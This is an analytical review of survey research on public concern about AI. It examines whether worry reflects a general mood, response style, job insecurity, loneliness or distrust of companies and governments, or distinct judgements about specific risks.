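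General concern about AI has little to do with the groups people belong to. Twelve traits, including age, income, politics, religiosity and self-rated knowledge of AI, together explained 8% of the variation in overall concern. Even 8% overstates how much they explain, since twelve irrelevant traits would explain about 3% by chance in a sample of this size. Women and people who described themselves as spiritual were slightly more concerned. Travis M. concluded that concern about AI had not become political "yet". The qualification was wise, because liberals and conservatives had moved far apart on extinction by September 2026.

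### How people rank the risks

People can see differences between AI risks even when their answers show a strong general factor, because correlations don't depend on the average level of concern about each risk. If everyone rated their fear of scams one point higher than their fear of superintelligence, the two ratings would correlate perfectly, even though everyone distinguished between the risks.

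Clearer Thinking's participants distinguished between AI risks. They were most concerned about misinformation, then about scams and authoritarian control, and these three were clearly ahead of the bottom twelve. Job losses came fourth, concentration of power fifth, and the gradual ceding of control to AI seventh. Superintelligence was thirteenth, ahead of only low-quality content, relationships with chatbots and the suffering of AI systems. AI suffering was the only item with an average below "somewhat concerned". Many adjacent items in the middle of the list could easily swap places in another sample, but dislike of AI alone would not explain why misinformation ranked at the top and AI suffering far below everything else.

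Other surveys found a partly similar order. The review *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) reports that people worldwide worry most about cybersecurity, followed by manipulation, privacy and jobs, and usually rate bias and inaccuracy lower. Bias and discrimination came tenth on Clearer Thinking's list.

Superintelligence's low position is harder to interpret. A person may think superintelligence would be the worst outcome but doubt that it will happen, and "how concerned are you?" combines the two judgements. Even experts' rankings can depend on how the question is asked. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, overreliance on AI and unsafe use ranked 20th of 24 risks by severity but 8th when experts picked the three that concerned them most. Part of the difference may come from who answered, because experts rated severity only in their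 own fields but could pick their top three from the whole list.

Political differences are another sign that people distinguish between AI risks. Conservatism was unrelated to overall concern, but more conservative participants were a little less concerned about AI causing inequality (a correlation of −0.22) and about bias (−0.16). A difference in general concern can't explain this, since it would have lowered all 16 answers. The bias result could be due to chance, given how many correlations the study examined, but the inequality result is too strong for that.

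Travis M. suggests that conservatives' general views of inequality carry over to AI. If so, some of the specific half isn't about AI either. People can tell AI inequality from AI weapons simply because they already had opinions about inequality and weapons. So a concern isn't substantive just because people can tell the risks apart.

In a small experiment within the study, all participants saw a one-sentence definition of each risk, and about half also read a longer description with examples. Average concern was 0.14 points higher among those who read the longer description, but the difference was not statistically significant. Travis M. takes this to mean that the extra information made no difference, but with about 200 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. A fixed mood would explain the weak response, but so would prior knowledge. Of the 403 participants,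 300 said they already knew at least a moderate amount about AI, so they may have learned little from the descriptions.

### Four groups and their views of local drivers

Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026), in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, grouped people instead of questions. They used latent class analysis, which assumes that the population consists of a few hidden groups and that, within each group, a person's answer to one question does not help predict their answer to another. They then looked for the groups that best reproduced the answers people gave.

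One study analysed the answers of 5,255 adults to a Pew survey from August 2024. Six of the nine questions asked about particular concerns: bias, impersonation, misuse of personal information, inaccurate information, loss of human connection and job losses. The others covered excitement about AI, trust in it and regulation. The analysis produced four groups.

| Group | Share of adults | Typical answer about the six concerns |
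|---|---|---|
| Extreme Alarm | 29.1% | Extremely concerned |
| Concerned Pragmatists | 42.8% | Very concerned |
| Moderate Skeptics | 17.5% | Somewhat concerned |
| AI Ambivalent | 10.6% | Mixed, often "not too" or "not at all" concerned |

Rafe and colleagues conclude that Americans form distinct types and do not simply range from low to high concern, but their groups don't give that claim much support. Three of the groups differ mainly in how concerned they are, as they would if a single scale had been divided into segments. The main statistical measure of fit also kept improving up to seven groups, the largest number they tried, as it might if there were no natural boundaries. They chose four because the gains were shrinking by then and adding a fifth would have left one group with only 1.5% of the sample.

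This analysis also shows signs of response style. Answers within a group should be unrelated, but 26 of the 36 pairs of questions were still related. The remaining relationships fell into two blocks, one among the six questions that used the same five-point scale and one among the other three. Rafe and colleagues regard this as a known feature of such models that does not invalidate the groups. Response style would produce the same pattern, but the six questions also share a subject, which could explain why their answers are related.

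The same survey asked whether six hazards, including speeding and drunk driving, were problems in the respondent's own community. The Extreme Alarm group rated all six as more serious than the AI Ambivalent group did. Rafe and colleagues see this as support for the cultural theory of risk, which holds that people judge very different dangers through the same worldview.

The result suggests only a weak general tendency to worry. Those two groups differed by 0.16 to 0.26 points on a three-point scale. The Extreme Alarm and Concerned Pragmatist groups differ greatly on AI but gave almost identical ratings to speeding and to drivers' use of phones. Worry about the roads also did not always rise with worry about AI, since the AI Ambivalent saw aggressive driving as slightly more serious than the Moderate Skeptics did. The comparison also does not adjust for age, sex or neighbourhood. Men were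 about twice as likely as women to be in the Ambivalent group, so if men also take road hazards less seriously, that would create part of the link.

Respondents also judged whether AI drives better or worse than people. The Moderate Skeptics favoured the human driver more than the Extreme Alarm group did, even though anyone who dislikes AI in general should favour the human. Rafe and colleagues attribute this to trust. Their own figures make that unlikely, because 79% of the Extreme Alarm group distrust AI with important decisions, compared with 46% of the Moderate Skeptics. They also suggest that the most alarmed people may think badly of human drivers as well as AI ones, which would put their answers near the middle of the scale. If so, this exception is a result of general pessimism too.

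Measuring anxiety itself is more direct. Hajek, Zwar and colleagues (2025), in *Translation and validation of the artificial intelligence anxiety scale in German*, gave 3,270 adults in Germany a 21-item questionnaire about fear of AI and a standard measure of anxiety symptoms. People with more anxiety symptoms tended to be more afraid of AI, but the correlation was 0.34, so anxiety symptoms account for only about 12% of the variation in fear of AI.

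### Scales with several dimensions

The German questionnaire divides fear of AI into four parts. A model with four factors fitted the answers far better than a model with one, scoring 0.96 against 0.67 on an index where 1 is a perfect fit. This result does not by itself show that Germans distinguish four kinds of AI risk.

Two of the parts overlap heavily. One covers job losses and dependence on AI, and the other covers misuse and AI getting out of control. Their scores correlated at 0.86, or about 0.91 after correcting for measurement error, so people who scored high on one usually scored high on the other. The most distinct part covers fear of learning to use AI, which is a worry about one's own abilities and hardly a view of AI risk.

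In the part on misuse and control, the item on misuse has a loading of 0.85 and the item on AI getting out of control has a loading of 0.93. Answers to the two items should therefore correlate at about 0.79, the product of their loadings. A researcher could learn very little from this questionnaire about who fears misuse and who fears loss of control. Response style probably makes the overlap look larger than it is, since all 21 statements are scored in the same direction and 18 of them begin with "I am afraid".

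Uğur and Dursun (2025) surveyed 1,151 people in Türkiye for *The social anatomy of AI anxiety*, using 63 statements, and found nine dimensions that together explained 64% of the variance. Much of the difference between this result and Clearer Thinking's single factor comes from the questionnaires. Uğur and Dursun took sets of three to 16 similar statements from existing scales, and statements that nearly paraphrase each other will cluster. Clearer Thinking asked one question per concern, so it had few similar questions that could cluster. Also, two of the nine dimensions, confidence with technology and willingness to learn about AI, are not fears.

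*What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) points out that much research on perceptions of AI concentrates on harms to society and assumes that the tools work. Someone whose main objection is that the tools don't work may have no good place to say so on a list of risks that makes the same assumption.

The Turkish answers do contain evidence that people separate the risks. Fear that AI will act against human control correlated at only 0.42 with fear for jobs, so the two shared about 17% of their variance, far less than in Germany. Women scored higher than men on suspicion of AI surveillance, but men scored higher on discomfort when dealing with AI directly, whereas a single underlying fear should have made the same sex score higher on both.

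Some of the other correlations are odd. Anxiety about AI correlated with willingness to learn about it (0.61), and suspicion of secret AI surveillance correlated with confidence in one's own technical skills (0.46). AI use could account for only about 0.02 of the 0.61, because users scored only slightly higher than non-users on both anxiety and willingness to learn. People who agree with whatever statement they are shown would produce this pattern.

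Uğur and Dursun argue instead that willingness to learn reduces anxiety once other fears are held constant, and its coefficient in their regression is negative. However, their published table reports a coefficient of −0.184, a standard error of 0.019 and a t-statistic of −3.83. The t-statistic is the coefficient divided by its standard error, which here would be about −9.7, so it would be unwise to rely much on this result.

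The best evidence that people tell one AI risk from another comes from *The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)* (Kieslich, Lünich and Marcinkowski, 2020). The scale was meant to be more detailed than an earlier measure, which combined four questions from a national fear survey into one score. In autumn 2019, three years before ChatGPT, the researchers randomly assigned 891 Germans to think about AI in lending, hiring or medicine. Participants then rated how threatening it would be for AI to recognize something, predict it, recommend an action or make the decision.

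On a scale from 1 to 5, AI that detects diseases scored 1.8, and AI that detects whether applicants are suitable for a job scored 3.2. Because the groups were random, the gap is unlikely to come from one group being more pessimistic or more inclined to give high ratings. Scores also differed by function, with AI that decides on a patient's treatment scoring 4.0, far above AI that detects the disease. The sample was highly educated and unrepresentative, which limits how far the averages apply to Germans in general but doesn't undermine the comparison between groups.

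Even here the four kinds of threat were highly correlated, and a model that gave each the same effect on fear fitted as well as one that let the effects differ. Kieslich and colleagues still advise against merging them into one overall threat score. That seems right, because a merged score would hide the large difference between a machine that detects a disease and one that chooses the treatment.

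### A mood or a belief

The general concern factor could reflect a coherent view of AI as well as a mood, since either would make people's answers rise and fall together. Someone who learns that a builder has been skipping inspections has reason to worry more about the wiring, the roof and the stairs. Similarly, someone who thinks that AI is becoming very powerful, and that neither companies nor governments are managing it well, has reason to expect more scams, more surveillance and a higher chance of humans losing control of AI.

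If general concern is mainly a belief that AI is poorly governed, more concerned people should be more likely to want stricter rules. The Pew data partly support this. According to Rafe and colleagues, 44% of the Moderate Skeptics said that regulation had not gone far enough, compared with 65% of the Concerned Pragmatists. But the figure rose only to 67% in the Extreme Alarm group, although there was room for it to rise further. The difference between "somewhat" and "very" concerned people therefore seems to reflect their opinions about AI, while the difference between "very" and "extremely" concerned people seems to have more to do with temperament or how they use the scale. The most alarmed may also have given up on regulators, which would lower their figure even if they think AI is very badly governed.

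In Clearer Thinking's study, concern about AI suffering rose with every other concern, which the governance reading does not easily explain. The correlations must have been at least about 0.15 to reach the reported significance. People who expect AI to be governed badly have reason to fear scams, but that expectation gives them little reason to think that software feels pain. A belief that AI is extremely capable might explain both concerns, since a very capable system could seem more dangerous and also more likely to have feelings. If that belief doesn't explain the link, mood or response style has to.

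A mixture of the two readings fits the evidence better than either alone, but a poll that reports one percentage for one risk cannot show how common each is. Comparing each answer with the same person's other answers would help. Someone who rates superintelligence a 4 and most other risks a 1 probably has a view about superintelligence. The same may be true of a person who rates every risk a 4, but a researcher would have to ask why they answered that way.

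## Job insecurity, loneliness and anxiety as predictors

If worry about AI stands in for other troubles, people who are lonely, anxious or insecure in their jobs should worry about AI more than others do. The most direct evidence on loneliness and unemployment comes from one American survey in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT, and it shows a weak connection. Newer studies measure some of these troubles better, but most cover only one kind of worry about AI.

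### The 2015 survey

Chapman University's yearly survey of fears reached 1,541 American adults in May 2015 through an online panel meant to represent the country. Respondents answered the question "How afraid are you of the following?" on a four-point scale from "not afraid" to "very afraid". Four items were about machines: robots that decide and act for themselves, robots that take over people's jobs, AI itself, and people relying on AI to get work done. In *Fear of Autonomous Robots and Artificial Intelligence*, Liang and Lee (2017) combined these four items into one score for fear of AI and compared it with people's other fears.

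Fear of AI correlated at 0.25 with fear of loneliness, 0.23 with fear of becoming unemployed and 0.36 with fear of drones. Liang and Lee called these effects substantial and suggested that people may expect robots to replace human company as well as human workers. But squaring the correlations shows that fear of loneliness accounts for only about 6% of the variation in fear of AI, fear of unemployment for about 5% and fear of drones for about 13%. Even if the fears of loneliness and unemployment were uncorrelated, they would together account for less than 12%. If they correlate at 0.3, which seems plausible for two fears, the total drops to about 9%.

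People's circumstances predicted even less. Sex, age, education, household income and employment status together explained under 3% of the variation. People without a job scored 1.98 on the four-point scale and people with one scored 1.89, a difference that could easily be chance. This comparison is a poor test of job insecurity, however. The people without jobs were less afraid of becoming unemployed than the people with jobs, probably because many of them had retired rather than lost a job.

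### Why the correlations are hard to interpret

Fear of loneliness is different from loneliness itself, so the 0.25 doesn't show that lonely people fear AI more. Someone with a happy marriage and many friends may dread being alone, and someone who has lived alone for years may no longer mind it.

Liang and Lee also measured each of the other fears with a single question, so a careless click or an odd reading of the word "loneliness" isn't averaged out by answers to other questions. Such errors usually make a correlation look too small. If people answered the loneliness question twice and their answers correlated at only 0.6, correcting for that error would raise the correlation to about 0.32 and the share of variance to about 10%.

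The link with fear of unemployment has the opposite problem, because one of the four AI items is about robots replacing workers. Anyone afraid of losing their job has a reason to tick that item, whatever they think of AI otherwise, so part of the link comes from how worry about AI was measured. That part may be small. The four items correlate with each other at about 0.76 on average. If the workforce item correlated at 0.35 with fear of unemployment and the other three at 0.16 each, the full score would correlate with it at 0.23, as observed. Without the workforce item, the score would correlate at about 0.17, and fear of unemployment would account for 3% of the variation instead of 5%.

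A more serious omission is general fearfulness. Suppose it correlates at 0.5 with fear of AI and at 0.5 with fear of loneliness, and that nothing else connects the two. They will still correlate at

0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25,

which is exactly what Liang and Lee found. The arithmetic is the same as for the general concern factor, except that the shared component now covers fears of everything and not just of AI. Chapman's long list of other fears would have made it possible to adjust for this, but Liang and Lee reported only the raw correlations.

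The German survey by Hajek and colleagues gives a check on whether loadings of 0.5 are realistic. Anxiety symptoms in that survey correlated at 0.34 with fear of AI. If general fearfulness had the same correlation with fear of AI in the American data, it would need to correlate at about 0.74 with fear of loneliness to produce the whole 0.25, which is high for a single survey question. But a habit of answering "afraid" to every item on a list would raise both correlations, and a symptom questionnaire wouldn't measure that habit. General fearfulness probably explains a good part of the link, and it could explain all of it.

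Fear of AI did differ from the other fears in how it varied with age. Older people were slightly more afraid of AI than younger people (a correlation of 0.05) but much less afraid of unemployment (−0.33) and somewhat less afraid of loneliness (−0.13). People with more education feared AI less, yet feared unemployment about as much as everyone else. If fear of AI were only fear of unemployment, it should also have fallen with age. Liang and Lee concluded that the fears are related but distinct, and their data support that better than any claim that fear of AI is displaced loneliness.

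A second paper on the same subject, *“You’re fired,” says the robot* (McClure, 2018), does not add independent evidence because it used the same survey wave, with the same 1,541 people. McClure, a sociologist, classed more than a third of them as "technophobes", who fear robots, AI and other technology they don't understand, and found that technophobes were three times as likely as others to fear unemployment.

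That result and a correlation of 0.23 can describe the same data, although the correlation sounds much weaker. If 35% of people are technophobes, and 30% of them fear unemployment compared with 10% of everyone else, the ratio is three, the correlation is about 0.25, and most technophobes don't fear unemployment.

McClure also disputes that general fearfulness is the explanation. In Baylor University's press release *People Afraid of Robots Are Much More Likely to Fear Losing Their Jobs* (2017), he says that people who fear losing their jobs to robots "are not simply a subgroup of generally fearful people". According to the release, technophobes fear automation more than romantic rejection, public speaking or police brutality. That ranking doesn't rule out general fearfulness, because generally fearful people also fear some things more than others. The release also reports that technophobes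 are much more likely to have anxiety-related mental health problems, which is what you would expect if many of them are generally fearful.

### Workers whose jobs are exposed to AI

Asking workers how likely they are to lose their job to AI is more informative than asking how afraid they are of unemployment. For *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 25,100 American workers in six waves between December 2024 and March 2026. On average, workers put the chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years at 20%. A minority with very high estimates pulls this average up; 53% of workers who don't use AI at work, and 40% of those who do, put the chance below 5%.

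Workers in more exposed occupations gave an average estimate of 21%, against 16% in less exposed ones. Workers' pessimism could not affect the measure of exposure, which came from an earlier study of which tasks language models can help with. Workers who used AI more were also more fearful. Within the same broad occupation and demographic group, an extra ten hours of AI use a week was associated with an estimate 3.2 percentage points higher. The more fearful half were more likely to use AI for programming, mathematics and designing technology, while the less fearful half were more likely to use it for writing.

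Hartley and colleagues think workers learn what AI can do by using it. A programmer who watches a model write working code has seen it do the core of the job, whereas a nurse who uses it to tidy up an email has not. If they are right, the worry is fully substantive, because it responds to evidence about AI. Their explanation also counts against the idea that people fear AI because they are unfamiliar with it. But the gap between more and less exposed workers is only five points, which leaves most of the 20% unexplained.

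The same study found no statistically significant effect of generative AI on job postings or layoffs in exposed occupations, and Hartley and colleagues say that the fears "are not borne out". That goes a little too far, because workers were estimating their chances over the next two years. A lack of layoffs so far is relevant to that estimate but can't refute it. The lack of layoffs does make it unlikely that workers were just reporting what had already happened to their colleagues.

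Education offers another check on whether fear follows exposure. Robots mostly threaten manual work, while chatbots are better at office work, so fear should have shifted towards more educated people. *Will AI Take My Job?* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) studied 48,403 people in 16 Latin American countries between 2017 and 2023, using questions mostly about robots, and found that less educated people were more afraid for jobs. *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (King's College London, 2026) found the reverse in Britain in April 2026, when 45% of graduate workers worried that AI would replace their own job, compared with 34% of non-graduates.

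The reversal is easier to explain if worry follows the technology than if it merely expresses hardship, because British graduates are not generally worse off than non-graduates. This evidence is suggestive at best, since the countries and questions differed. In Germany, Hajek and colleagues still found the highest fear of AI among people with little education in January 2025, although their scale includes fear of learning to use AI, which schooling may reduce.

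Cremaschi and colleagues also had data on how people saw the national economy and their own family's economic future. They built their model by repeatedly adding whichever variable most improved its predictions of answers not used to fit it, stopping when no variable improved them further. Education and political orientation were the most consistent predictors across countries and years. People on the left were more afraid in the earlier years, but that pattern later weakened and sometimes reversed. If the fear were mainly general economic pessimism, people's economic outlook should have predicted it better than their politics did.

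### Worry for oneself and worry for society

In the King's College London survey, as in the American polls, people were more worried about jobs in general than about their own. Among workers, 69% were very or somewhat worried about the economic impact of job losses caused by AI, but only 38% were worried about AI replacing their own job, including 16% who were very worried. Another 55% were not worried about AI replacing their own job.

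Since 69% of workers were worried about the economy and 38% about their own jobs, at least 31% were worried about the economy without saying they were worried for themselves. They make up at least 45% of those worried about the economy. Personal job insecurity can't be driving their worry, unless they didn't admit it to pollsters or to themselves.

Worry about the economy was also similar across groups. King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026) reports it among 69% of young people, 68% of university students and 63% of employers. The employers were senior decision-makers in firms with more than ten staff, and 22% had already made people redundant or hired fewer because of AI. They are far less likely than their employees to lose a job to AI, yet they were nearly as likely as the young people and students to worry about its wider effects.

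The gap between personal and societal worry may instead reflect a general habit of expecting AI to hurt others more than oneself. On a question in the same survey that wasn't about jobs, 60% thought AI had harmed other people's ability to think, but only 27% thought it had harmed their own. The habit could come from the news, which is full of other people's misfortunes, or from a reluctance to admit weakness. Either would mean that the 69% overstates what people expect from their own experience, or that the 38% understates it.

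"Oneself" is also too narrow a category. Half of British parents with children under 30 worried about what AI would do to their child's career. A mother with a secure pension and a son studying accountancy has a personal stake that a question about her own job would miss.

Surveys that mix the two worries produce misleading trends. The Latin American question in 2017 was whether AI and robots would destroy more jobs than they create. In 2018 it was whether robots would take the respondent's job or a family member's, and in 2020 and 2023 it was only about the respondent's own job, within ten years. Cremaschi and colleagues treat the four versions as equivalent, though they acknowledge that the wording may explain part of the apparent peak in 2018, when 84% agreed. No respondent in any of the 16 countries strongly disagreed that year, which seems more likely to reflect a change in how the pollster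 recorded answers than a real absence of strong disagreement.

The best correlational evidence for the economic version of the proxy view concerns worry for society. In *Are Robots/AI Viewed as More of a Workforce Threat in Unequal Societies?*, Shoss and Ciarlante (2022) used a 2017 European survey to compare countries by the Gini index, a measure of income inequality. People in more unequal countries were more likely to see robots and AI as a threat to jobs in general. The link remained after Shoss and Ciarlante adjusted for how threatened people felt in their own job, their technology skills and demographics. It also held with a broader index that includes inequality in health and education, and with people's own impressions of inequality.

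This is close to what we would expect from Chiang's remark about Denmark. Shoss and Ciarlante suggest that inequality makes people more anxious about their status and quicker to see any disruption as a threat. But people in unequal countries may also have noticed that the gains from earlier technologies went to a few people, and expect the same of AI. That is a belief about AI's likely effects, and Britons seem to share it, since 65% expect the economic benefits to go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies.

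The European survey covered thousands of people but at most a few dozen countries, which differ in much besides inequality. An earlier study by Dekker and colleagues, which Shoss and Ciarlante review, offers little support for Chiang's view. It found that only about 10% of the variation in fear of robots was between countries, while the rest was among people living under the same welfare state. The strength of a country's safety net did not consistently predict that fear.

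### Loneliness and anxiety, measured directly

The German survey comes closest to measuring mental states properly, because it used standard questionnaires for anxiety and depression. Depressive symptoms correlated with fear of AI at 0.32, almost as strongly as anxiety symptoms did. Life satisfaction and sense of purpose had weaker, negative correlations with fear of AI (−0.16 and −0.21), meaning that people with less of either tended to fear AI more. Because depression, anxiety and dissatisfaction tend to occur together, all four measures probably reflect the same general unhappiness, so their shares of variance can't simply be added up.

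Retired people were among the most afraid of AI. They have no job to lose, so job insecurity can't explain their fear, although difficulty with new technology might. Loneliness might explain why divorced and widowed people also scored high, but so might age, since many of them are older. Hajek and colleagues asked about loneliness in the same questionnaire but did not include it among their published correlations, so the data for the most obvious test of the loneliness theory apparently already exist.

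Other researchers have proposed the loneliness theory with less direct support. The Hungarian study *General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale (GAAIS)* interprets part of people's negative attitudes to AI as fear of losing attachments combined with a need for security. It proposes that repeated good experiences with AI could reduce loneliness and improve people's attitudes to AI, but warns that they might become dependent on it. This is an interpretation of links between personality and attitudes, and the study did not show that people became less afraid of AI after becoming less lonely.

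Symptoms can come and go, so a better test of whether worriers are anxious by nature would use a lasting trait, usually neuroticism, the tendency to feel negative emotions easily. Among Chinese medical students, *Personality, usage, and perceptions of AI in medical education* links neuroticism to concern about data privacy and security. More agreeable students were less concerned that AI would make care less humane. Different concerns therefore went with different traits, which a single anxious temperament would not produce. But the personality test was very short, the effects were small, and medical students are thinking more about AI in hospitals than about superintelligence.

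Tan, He and colleagues (2025), in *Born to Fear the Machine?*, looked for inherited influences on people's attitudes. They compared identical twins, who share virtually all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary between people. If identical twins are more alike in their attitudes, genes probably play some part. The questionnaires measured personal unease, such as feeling nervous around robots, separately from worries about society, such as lost jobs and the need for regulation.

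In a Chinese twin study, personal unease about AI shared genetic influences with victim sensitivity, a readiness to feel cheated or exploited. Anxiety about AI being misused or getting out of control shared genetic influences with respect for authority and tradition. If the second link is real, even fear of losing control of AI partly reflects temperament. These estimates are rough because they come from a single sample of only 162 pairs of twins.

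No study so far appears to have measured loneliness, exposure to AI at work and trait anxiety in the same people and compared how well each predicts concern about several separate AI risks. Uğur and Dursun come partway by distinguishing fear for jobs from fear of a machine revolt, but they measured neither loneliness nor trait anxiety. The strongest predictors in their analysis were other fears about AI, and predicting anxiety about AI from suspicion of AI does little to explain what causes either.

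The missing study would not be hard to design. It would measure job insecurity, trait anxiety and worry about several AI risks in the same people. If job insecurity leads people to judge AI by what it does to their work, it should strongly predict worry about unemployment but hardly predict worry about deepfakes or engineered plagues. Trait anxiety should predict all of these worries about equally. If job insecurity still predicted fear of extinction among people with the same level of trait anxiety, that would be good evidence that this fear stands in for worry about work, since having an insecure job gives a person little information about whether engineers can control a superintelligence.

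### Which comes first

Job insecurity could result from worry about AI rather than cause it, and the two papers on the 2015 survey treat the link in opposite directions. Liang and Lee asked what other fears go along with fear of AI, and suggested that a person's need for company might make robots seem threatening. McClure used the same survey answers to ask whether fear of technology worsens fear of unemployment.

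Recent workplace research often models the relationship in the same direction as McClure, from anxiety about AI to job insecurity. Wu (2026), in *Corporate sustainability and artificial intelligence-enabled workforce transformation*, surveyed 530 employees in China and fitted a model in which AI at work leads to anxiety about AI, which leads to job insecurity and then to lower wellbeing. The link between anxiety and insecurity was strong (standardized coefficient 0.587). But Wu surveyed people only once and chose the order of the steps in advance. When a model contains only two standardized scores, the coefficient is the same whichever comes first, so a strong link is not evidence for the chosen order.

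AI may also cause loneliness. Bather, Cuevas and colleagues (2026), in *Associations of artificial intelligence use at work with psychological distress*, analysed answers from 6,238 employed American adults in March 2026, of whom 26% felt lonely at least sometimes. Workers who used AI for more kinds of task were more likely to be lonely. A typical increase in use (one standard deviation) was associated with a 13% higher rate of loneliness, which would raise 26% to roughly 30%. One possible reason is that people ask a chatbot instead of a colleague. Another is that lonely people turn to chatbots because they have nobody to ask.

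The link between AI use and loneliness only appeared after statistical adjustment. Without it, the rate was 4% higher, which could easily be chance. Workers who use AI are more often married and much better paid, and such people tend to be less lonely, so the raw comparison may have hidden a real effect. The result may also depend on which variables the researchers chose to hold constant. They found no link between AI use and psychological distress. Since they did not ask whether anyone was worried about AI, their result can't confirm the loneliness theory, but it does show how loneliness and worry about AI could go together without one causing the other. Someone whose office has become quieter since chatbots were introduced may be lonelier and also have good reason to think worse of AI.

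Even the finding that heavy users fear more for their jobs could mean that fear leads to use. Hartley and colleagues think use teaches people what AI can do, but a worker who already expects to be replaced has a strong motive to practise with AI to keep up. Following the same workers over time would help to distinguish these explanations. If hours of use in spring predicted a rise in fear by autumn, and fear in spring did not predict a rise in use, the learning explanation would be much more plausible. A surer method is to change how secure people feel and measure whether their views of AI change, as researchers have tried to do in randomized experiments on threats to jobs.

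## Distrust of companies and governments as a predictor

Distrust is another possible source of worry about AI. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 73% were concerned about human survival. These figures are consistent with distrust causing worry, but the share of Americans who held both views could be anywhere from 47% to 73%. Even a complete overlap would not show whether distrust replaces a judgement about AI or is part of one. For example, someone who avoids an airline because its mechanics cut corners both distrusts the airline and fears a crash.

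### Trust in people, institutions and technology

Researchers use "trust" to mean at least three things. Generalized trust is confidence in other people in general. Institutional trust is confidence in a particular kind of organization, such as a government or a company. Trust in a technology is confidence that it works and does no harm. A person can easily have one kind without another. They may trust their neighbours but not Congress, or rely every day on a chatbot from a company they distrust.

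Generalized trust has very little to do with views of AI. *Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2026) describes an automated survey that has asked a new group of 11 Americans every day since April 2024 whether they support further development of AI. By the end of May 2026, it had reached 8,551 people. Respondents also said whether most people can be trusted or "you can't be too careful". On a scale from −3 to +3, average support was 1.11 in the trusting group and 0.89 in the careful group. With a sample this large, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is tiny. The width of its confidence interval suggests that generalized trust accounts for less than 0.5% of the variation in support.

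Willingness to take risks mattered much more. Each extra point on a scale from 0 to 10 went with 0.20 points more support for AI, so the boldest people scored about two points higher than the most cautious. By the same kind of calculation, willingness to take risks accounts for roughly 8% of the variation in support. Jones reasonably takes this as a sign that people see AI as risky, since willingness to take risks should make little difference to someone who thinks AI is safe. However, support for AI isn't the opposite of worry, because a person can be frightened of AI and still want companies to develop it for the sake of new medicines.

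The trust question allowed only two answers, which may have hidden a stronger link, and Jones suggests that trust in institutions might predict support better. One hint of this in the survey is that Republicans' support for AI overtook Democrats' in December 2024, a month after Republicans won the presidency and both houses of Congress. Jones's tentative explanation is that people are readier to support a powerful technology when their own party is in power, which a question about trust in "most people" would not measure.

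For *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen asked 1,330 American adults in May 2024 how concerned they were about eight possible outcomes of AI, including realistic photos and audio clips that spread false information before an election, scam calls, robot doctors and conscious robots. Average concern was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7. They measured what they call trust in science with a single seven-point question, which asked whether science lets us overcome almost any problem or creates unintended consequences and replaces old problems with new ones. Each additional point of trust was associated with 0.17 points less concern, after adjustment for demographics, use of AI writing tools and views on innovation, so people at opposite ends of the trust scale differed by about one point in concern.

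One point is a substantial difference, but the question is about the record of science as a whole, not whether scientists are honest or companies responsible. Palm and colleagues cite earlier work that separates trust in a technology from trust in the people who make it, and their question fits neither category well. If someone believes that new technologies usually bring new problems, worry about AI follows directly. They may be wrong about science, but their reasoning is an argument about AI and not obviously a substitute for one.

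### Separating trust in government from trust in companies

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) is the most useful of these studies because it measured several kinds of trust in the same people. It used a survey of 1,099 American adults from May to July 2023. Perceived risk was the average of each person's answers to four questions: whether AI is likely to cause human extinction, and whether it may harm the respondent, people in the United States, and future generations.

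People with less trust of any kind saw more risk. The study doesn't report a regression predicting perceived risk from the three kinds of trust together, but the published correlations are enough to calculate one. The last column of the table gives the result, which is not adjusted for demographics.

| Trust in | Correlation with perceived risk | Share of variance | Coefficient with the other two held constant |
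|---|---|---|---|
| Governments | −0.31 | 10% | 0.01 |
| AI companies | −0.39 | 15% | −0.19 |
| AI technology | −0.43 | 18% | −0.31 |

Together, the three kinds of trust account for about 20% of the variation in perceived risk, hardly more than trust in the technology does alone. Trust in governments adds nothing once the other two are taken into account. It correlates with perceived risk (−0.31) because people who trust governments usually trust AI companies too (0.68). A survey that asked only about government would have made distrust of government look like a cause of worry, when it may just accompany distrust of companies.

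This counts somewhat against the idea that Americans take out their anger at the government on AI. But respondents were told that AI systems have many parts and asked how far they trusted several of them, including "governments". They weren't asked about government in general, so someone furious about taxes or immigration may not have had those issues in mind when answering.

Trust in government can even change sign, depending on what else the researchers include. Bullock and colleagues combined their government question with two others, on whether governments have the power to regulate AI and can enforce the rules effectively. This combined score had almost no correlation with support for slowing AI down (−0.05). Yet trust in companies correlated at −0.41 with support for a slowdown and at 0.50 with the combined score. Holding trust in companies constant gives government trust a coefficient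 of

(−0.05 + 0.41 × 0.50) / (1 − 0.50²) = 0.155 / 0.75 ≈ 0.21,

close to the 0.23 that Bullock and colleagues report after also adjusting for trust in AI and demographics. People who trust the government are more willing to let it slow AI down, but they also tend to trust AI companies and so see less need for a slowdown. The two tendencies nearly cancel out. One study could therefore report that trust in government is irrelevant and another that it increases support for regulation, with both working from the same answers.

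Including the two added questions weakened the correlation between government trust and perceived risk from −0.31 to −0.12, so those questions must themselves have had practically no correlation with perceived risk. Americans who thought the government could control AI development therefore saw about as much danger as those who thought it couldn't. If people worried mainly because regulators looked too weak, those who thought the government could control AI should have worried less. They may have thought, though, that the government wouldn't use its power.

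Party differences also suggest that distrust of the regulator isn't the main source of worry about AI. According to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, the two parties were almost equally concerned about AI in June 2025 but differ widely in how much they trust the United States to regulate it. Pew Research Center (2025) puts overall trust in American regulation at 44%. If distrust were the main source of concern, the more distrustful party should have been clearly more concerned, unless some other difference between the parties cancelled out the effect.

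### Trust questions that already contain the worry

The link with trust in companies is harder to interpret than it looks in the table, because the questions about trust overlap with the questions about risk. Bullock and colleagues measured trust in AI companies by averaging a question about companies with two more specific ones, which asked whether the creators of large language models "put safety over profits" and whether creators of an AI can control all its current and future versions. Anyone who answers no to the question about control already expects a loss of control and would naturally see more risk too, so the correlation partly measures whether people answer consistently.

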